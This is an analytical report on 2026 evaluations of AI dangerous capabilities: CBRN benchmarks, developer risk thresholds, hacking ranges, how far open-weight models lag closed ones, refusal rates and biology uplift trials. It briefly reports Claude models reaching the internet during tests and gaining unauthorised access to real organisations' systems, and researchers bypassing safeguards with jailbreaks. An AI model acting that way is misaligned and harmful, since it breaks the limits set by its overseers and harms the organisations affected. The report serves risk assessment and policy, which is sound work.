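There is less public evidence on chemical weapons. The AI Security Institute tests models on more than 280 open-ended questions in each of chemistry and biology. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models first outscored the biology experts in early 2024 and the chemistry experts later that year. The chemistry questions cover general chemistry and laboratory technique, so they measure background knowledge that a weapons project would need, but also much that is irrelevant to one.

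The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemical security and hacking. Researchers mostly use it to check whether they have removed dangerous knowledge from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that a lower score doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

Anthropic also asked specialists to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. These ratings are too few and too far apart to show much about what the model adds in chemistry. Biologists gave a median of 2, meaning that the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields.

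For nuclear and radiological weapons, developers mostly publish overall verdicts. Google DeepMind, for example, assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers together. *BioTIER* (2026), which proposes a test of whether models refuse the right biology requests, reports that Google placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for this group, although Gemini 3 Pro reached an earlier "alert" threshold. These verdicts don't show how much either model knows about nuclear weapons. A detailed public test would be hard to write because its answer key would contain weapons secrets. Even with help from a model that knew all the answers, a bomb maker would still need enriched uranium or plutonium.

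### The thresholds developers use

Developers have to use these results to make decisions about release. The largest companies do this by defining thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities that require stronger safeguards if a model has them.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It meets the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

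Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The company calls the CB-1 label a precaution, because it is hard to be sure whether a model meets the definition. In November it also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and hacking safeguards and is open to everyone, while only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use Mythos.

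The tests behind the Mythos 5.2 decision gave mixed results. Teams had 16 hours to write research plans with the model's help, in one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these findings from the system card and agrees that the model falls short of CB-2. But he complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have reversed the decision, and he doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

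Anthropic found faults in Mythos 5.1 that explain why speed and good references weren't enough. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, gave dose figures that turned out to be guesses, and produced plans that ignored limits on staff and space. Users who knew the subject tended to catch the mistakes, while others carried them into the next step. This suggests a model can help an expert more than a beginner even when it gives both the same answer.

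It also leaves open the risk that a model below the CB-2 threshold could significantly help states and other well-equipped groups. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called the CB-2 decision "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mowshowitz had already objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the company had narrowed CB-2, which used to cover models that significantly help attackers develop new weapons and now covers only those that can replace scarce experts. Mythos 5 might well have met the earlier definition. Anthropic can reply that scarce expertise is the real obstacle, and it did give Mythos 5 extra biology safeguards without applying the CB-2 label.

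The decision also depends heavily on human judges, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* notes in the case of Mythos 5.1. There may be no better option now, since the models pass most of the automatic tests. But panels of specialists are small and slow, and their members can disagree as widely as Anthropic's chemists did.

A threshold makes people safer only if the safeguards it triggers work. With its safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk requests in the BioTIER test, while the best systems refuse more than 90%.

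OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the company's highest threshold, for hacking. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it widely, with stronger safeguards.

### Hacking puzzles and real software

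The simplest hacking tests are puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. A tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to find the weakness and retrieve the text. Grading is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't.

The AI Security Institute sorts its puzzles into four levels, from those a technically minded amateur could solve to those that normally require more than ten years of experience. At the second level, for apprentices, models succeeded just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. No model could solve an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

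Writers of hacking puzzles plant the flaw on purpose, and each puzzle tests one skill at a time. Exploit development is harder because the model has to find a usable flaw in ordinary software, which may not have one, and write a program that takes advantage of it. The testing company Irregular assessed this with 226 challenges on current software and hardware, in which it planted no flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

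| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the predicted difficulty is only a rough guide to how well a model will do. GPT-6 Astra also discovered several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database program, and Irregular is reporting them to the suppliers. Some successes would be less useful to a real attacker. In one browser challenge, the testers had switched off a protective layer that ordinary users have. A real attacker would need a second flaw to get through that layer.

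Irregular concludes that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. OpenAI's phrase "well-protected" must therefore include many systems that lack the best protection. Most organisations also lack it.

Anthropic's models have also improved quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, a test named after the public catalogue of software flaws, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. The company does not say there how many of the flaws in the test the model could have read about during training.

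### Cyber ranges

After breaking into one machine, an intruder usually has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and gain more control. A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can see whether a model can do all of this in sequence.

The AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and instructions to attack it. In April 2026 the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

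A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six attempts out of ten. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the chance of finishing would be p³², where p is the chance of completing one step. Finishing three times in ten would require p to be about 96.3%, and finishing six times in ten about 98.4%. The steps in a real attack vary in difficulty and depend on each other, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability at each step can double the number of complete attacks.

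The later version also completed the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version had got stuck in that range's office computers and had not reached the industrial part. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed far above the earlier trend, and that the institute's existing tests had become too easy to measure such models.

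Models also do better with more computing power. The institute allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. At the November 2026 price of Mythos 5.2, $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, 100 million tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000. A well-funded attacker could pay for hundreds of attempts.

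Developers of newer closed models have mostly published results on a different test, CyScenarioBench, which also requires a long attack with many stages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Anthropic reports 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. The two companies' models were tested on different tasks, so these figures can't show which company's model is better at hacking.

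Most ranges have no one trying to stop the attack. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. The institute is planning ranges with monitoring and defenders who respond.

Irregular's results give a reason to take this gap seriously. On Irregular's shorter tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may have become much better at breaking in without getting better at staying hidden. But real networks are not always harder to attack than simulated ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet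 during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

### How long a task a model can finish

Test scores are hard to compare over several years because testers replace each test once models master it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure that avoids this problem. Testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model rated at one hour usually completes shorter tasks and fails at longer ones. The hour is the human's time, and the model may need much less.

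Using this method, the AI Security Institute found that the length of hacking task a model could finish rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It estimated that this length doubled at least every eight months or so. The Tokenfeed news item *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* reports that the institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026. At that rate, the length would grow 5.9 times as great in a year, compared with 2.8 times if it doubled every eight months.

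Even the faster rate may understate progress. Starting from one hour in mid-2025, a model would reach 20 hours in spring 2028 at the slower rate and in early 2027 at the faster one. In the first half of 2026, Mythos Preview was already finishing a 20-hour range in more than half of its attempts. But that was a single range without defenders, while the institute's measure averages over many tasks. The human times are also estimates, and if experts overestimate how long the harder tasks take, progress will look faster than it is.

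### AI skill combined with idle hardware

Two records set in September 2026 show what such skill can do with plenty of computing power. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make it. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition factored one of 862 bits with the help of the company's coding agent, Devin. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits using Claude.

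Neither factorisation needed a new mathematical method. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) describes how the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, the chips that data centres use for AI, and ran it on machines that would otherwise have stood idle. Many organisations own enough of these processors but would once have needed rare specialists to program them. Weis thinks organisations with large fleets could now break 1024-bit keys, which some older systems still use.

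## Measurements of how quickly capabilities reach open models

Closed models hold most of the records in hacking tests, and their developers can monitor and ban users. That control matters less once an open-weight model can do the same things. Researchers have measured this delay, or lag, mostly for hacking and general ability, and much less for biology, chemistry or persuasion. The lag measures only how soon a capability becomes available, not whether anyone misuses it.

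### How to calculate a lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by testing an open-weight model, finding the closed model that did about as well, and subtracting one release date from the other. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 soon after the Chinese company Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Both came out in early February, so the lag was four months. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network with a 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025, so the lag was nearly seven months.

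AISI's estimate of four to seven months combines two results for one model, four months on short tasks and seven on simulated networks, and the range is not a margin of error. AISI trusts the seven-month figure less because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the attack and then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep a long plan going, and the number of steps it completed can't show which.

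The choice of test mattered even more for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. It lagged by five months on the short tasks. On the network, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking, so V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months there.

How much weaker an open-weight model is depends on both its lag in months and how fast closed models are improving. If the length of hacking task that closed models can finish doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, a closed model with a four-month lead can finish tasks 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)) as the open-weight model can. With a seven-month lead, it can finish tasks 2.8 times as long.

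### Why the estimates differ

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is AISI's American counterpart. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers software, science and mathematics as well as hacking. Epoch AI combines many tests into one general index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index for hacking alone. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 tests, eight of them private. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses general scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

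| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, during 2025 | Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best one on each day since January | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | Several | 4 to 6 |
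| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | Several | 8 to 10 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

Much of the spread comes from whether the tests are public. Developers can train a model on public questions, or on very similar ones, and raise its score without making it much better at anything else. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

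However, private tests can exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and *How far behind are open models?* points out that a faulty set-up at one of these companies can lower scores without anyone noticing.

The estimates also measure the lag from different dates. AISI counts from the open-weight model's release. Barry counts six to seven months back from mid-October, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so counting from its release would shorten the lag by about two months. A lag measured Barry's way grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the underlying scores: 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, 160 for GLM-5.3, 162 for GPT-5.5 from April, and 171 for the two leading closed models in October.

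Epoch AI's general figure of four months depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. Epoch AI counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

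All of these calculations start from a good open-weight model and find the earlier closed model that it equals. Defenders would rather know when an open model will match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens. AISI's July estimate leaves out the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, because no open-weight model that it had tested had matched them. Epoch adds that the true lag may be longer, because developers keep some of their best models private and its index can't include them.

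Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found a smaller gap in hacking in mid-2026 than in 2025. But Epoch's average gap in general capabilities was three months from 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than its 2026 figure. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap has grown since its low in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 matched several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier. Both trends may be real if open-weight developers have been catching up faster in hacking than in other skills.

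### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the best American models 28.5. Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16 steps in AISI's earlier tests, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind it on this network.

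Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits for software flaws. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The top American models averaged 76%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). On average, those models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

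The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who trains a model on Claude's answers would collect few examples of such work. The resulting model could then match Claude on ordinary tests but not at hacking. This explanation would fit the results, but the results don't establish how Moonshot trained the model.

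In October Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in November it published the weights. Moonshot said it had first removed hacking-related training data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says it is unusual for a product launch to include an account of how the company measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits. He also notes that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights came out.

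AISI then tested the model on three new simulated networks with stronger security than its earlier ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach this level. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the results:

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
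|---|---|---|
| Small company network | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| Harder version of the same network | Completed once | Came close |
| Hardest network | Not completed | Not completed |

With so few attempts, Kimi's extra successes don't show that it is better at hacking. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, about four months before Kimi was released and five months before its weights were published. Closed models had improved by then, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both completed the hardest network. None of the three networks had human defenders.

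The effect of Moonshot's decision to remove the data is hard to judge because there are no public results for a version trained with it. The model may be worse at writing exploits but still do well at attacking networks, which also involves exploring, planning and using stolen passwords. Even without the data, it is as good at these attacks as a model that Anthropic lets only approved organisations use. Anyone with the weights can also try to restore the missing skill by retraining the model.

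The Kimi result also helps show how long the April jump in hacking ability was limited to closed models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so if Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking, an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview within about seven months. Researchers at Anthropic think it happened sooner. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) put GLM-5.3, from August, in the same class as Mythos Preview because it can also build complete attacks on its own. Epoch scored GLM-5.3 five points lower.

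### What the models cost to run and what they refuse

AISI compared costs by pairing each open-weight model with the closed model it had matched on the short tasks. Of these tasks, it counted only those that both models solved every time. An attempt on The Last Ones used 100 million tokens.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task: Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
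| Short task: Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |
| Network attempt: Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 | $46 | 1.8 |
| Network attempt: Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 | $1.19 | 71 |

DeepSeek's network attempts were very cheap, but they did not get as far through the attack as those of Opus 4.5. AISI estimated that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, but gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

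AISI based the comparison in the table on the prices developers advertise for their own hosted services. Running a large model privately takes much more equipment. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of at least 35 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics processors match the frontier within a year. The lag is therefore longer than the headline figures for someone who wants to work at home without involving an outside company.

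How often a model refuses depends heavily on how the tester words the task. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of its ten exploit-writing tasks without that framing. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, also tested GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The model refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

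Other open-weight models behaved much like GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of them. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so this comparison needs an independent check. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

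These results understate what a determined user can get from an open-weight model, because someone with the weights can remove its refusals. Closed models' safeguards can also be bypassed. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to do this with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that each method worked on many kinds of request.

Refusals can also make the lag shorter in practice than in these measurements. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". CAISI and AISI turned off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability, but the public gets these models with the filters on. An attacker who can't get past those filters may already get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a more capable closed model.

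### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it also published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study of how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a skilled attacker. Wallace and colleagues retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its "High" threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models of the time, the retrained model may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

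The method was better than testing only the version a developer plans to release, since an attacker can alter that version. But comparing a new model with existing open-weight ones runs into the "boiling frog" problem, in which each release can add only a little risk while the total grows large.

The 2025 results are also little guide to today's models. In tests from that year, CAISI scored gpt-oss at 42% on CVE-Bench, a test that uses known software flaws, and GPT-5 at 66%. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and o3 scores 147. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 152. Less than nine months after OpenAI's study, an open-weight model had therefore passed o3, the study's reassuring closed-model comparison, at least in general ability. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

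### The case for publishing weights

AISI warns about the risks of open-weight models but also sees substantial benefits in them. It says they allow private hosting and safety research, and that users pay only for computing. Users can also rely on a model staying the same, because nobody else can change or withdraw their copy.

Defenders also need capable models that don't refuse. Someone checking their own hospital's network for weaknesses may have to make the same requests as an attacker, and could get the same refusals that stopped SaferAI's test. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. He concludes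 that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities.

Open-weight models also prevent a few companies and governments from deciding who may use AI and for what. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. The order showed defenders in other countries that another government could cut off a tool they depended on. A downloaded model doesn't carry this risk, although its user still needs processors to run it.

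Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, defends openness on the grounds that the feared catastrophe has not arrived. Earlier in October he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in April, with more attacks but no sudden change in the level of danger. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light, he wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and he now expects an expensive and difficult period of repair. His original evidence also covered only a short period. Criminals may take longer than a month to adopt a new tool, and the public may learn of their attacks even later.

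### Whether restrictions can still buy time

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is the best evidence that a delay can be useful. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. But publishing a repair can reveal the flaw it fixes. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the repairs reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Lambert points out that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

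The June order delayed access for less time than its supporters might have hoped. By November anyone, including the foreign nationals it excluded, could download a model comparable to Mythos 5 on AISI's tests. Controls on processors would have done little to prevent a single attack that costs $42. At that price a thousand successful attacks would cost $42,000, which some criminal groups could afford, though attacks on well-defended targets would cost more. If The Decoder is right about distillation, filters on closed models may do more to slow the spread of hacking skill, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that any such delay is short.

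American rules also don't bind the companies that publish the most capable open-weight models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't yet cover open-weight ones. Raschka's estimate of a three-month lag is based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, so even a complete American ban on publishing weights wouldn't change it. He puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. If Chinese companies stopped publishing new weights and American ones continued, future lags might be about three months longer. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has backed open weights while calling for human control of AI. Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on hacking or biological weapons.

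## Trials with people: does AI help novices with biology?

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so any help a closed model gives with biology will soon be available to everyone who can run a large model. How much a model helps also depends on the user. A beginner may misread a correct answer, trust a wrong one, or understand the answer and still ruin the experiment. Researchers study this by giving people a task, letting some of them use AI, and comparing the results.

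### How an uplift trial works

The best evidence comes from randomised controlled trials, the method doctors use to test new drugs. Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly choose which of them can use AI. With enough volunteers, the two groups will be about equally able and hard-working, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

The control group usually keeps internet access, because an attacker without AI would still have it. Comparing people who have AI with people who have neither AI nor the internet would mostly measure the value of looking things up. Researchers also have to stop the control group from using AI, even by accident, which now means blocking both chatbots and the AI summaries at the top of search results.

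Volunteers should resemble the attackers the researchers are worried about. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) wanted people with a little scientific training. For biology, they accepted anyone who had passed at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject.

Researchers can publish their definition of success before the trial starts, so they can't later pick whichever measure looks best. They also don't tell the graders which volunteers had AI.

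Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every trial uses a substitute. In a laboratory trial, volunteers do tasks with harmless materials that require some of the same skills. In a planning trial, they write down what they would do, and experts judge whether it would work. But someone who succeeds with a harmless material might fail with a dangerous one, and a convincing plan may fail when someone tries to carry it out.

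*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies that AI improves performance, and a trial may not find that it does.

### The first trials tested written plans

In a trial published in 2024, the American research institute RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. Gupta and colleagues report that the two groups' plans were about equally viable, and that chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.64). RAND used models from the summer of 2023, which sometimes refused to help.

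OpenAI ran a larger trial the same year with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic's 2025 trial gave a different result. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues list a 2.53-fold gain for Claude Opus 4. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stricter safeguards.

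Two years of large improvements in the models may explain the change. But Anthropic also removed the refusals that had hindered RAND's teams, set a different task and scored it differently. With only eight to ten people in a group, one unusually able person can also shift the average. None of these trials could show whether anyone could have done the practical work.

### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

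Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical work directly. Their trial had 153 participants, while earlier laboratory trials had ten at most. Most were undergraduates, and nearly all had very little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

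Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a control group that used only the internet and 77 to a group that also used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. The control group could search, watch videos and read forums. Neither group could post questions or send messages, so nobody could ask an expert for help.

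The researchers set five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The virus was harmless and couldn't reproduce on its own. The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

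| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks, a difference far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either.

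Growing cells came closest to showing a statistically significant difference (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of AI users succeeded at it, compared with 63% of the others, a significant difference (P = 0.025). AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

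In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. AI users first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI grew less convinced that it helped them, and people without it grew more convinced that it would have.

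### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

The P-value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. This is far from proof that AI makes no difference. If just two more AI users had finished, their group would have come out ahead. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be.

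Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of participants to finish without AI and 40% with it, but only 6.6% of the internet group finished. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

The trial is much better evidence against the effect that people expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result beforehand. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. At that rate, about 21 AI users would have finished, but only four did.

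Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all is about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose in advance.

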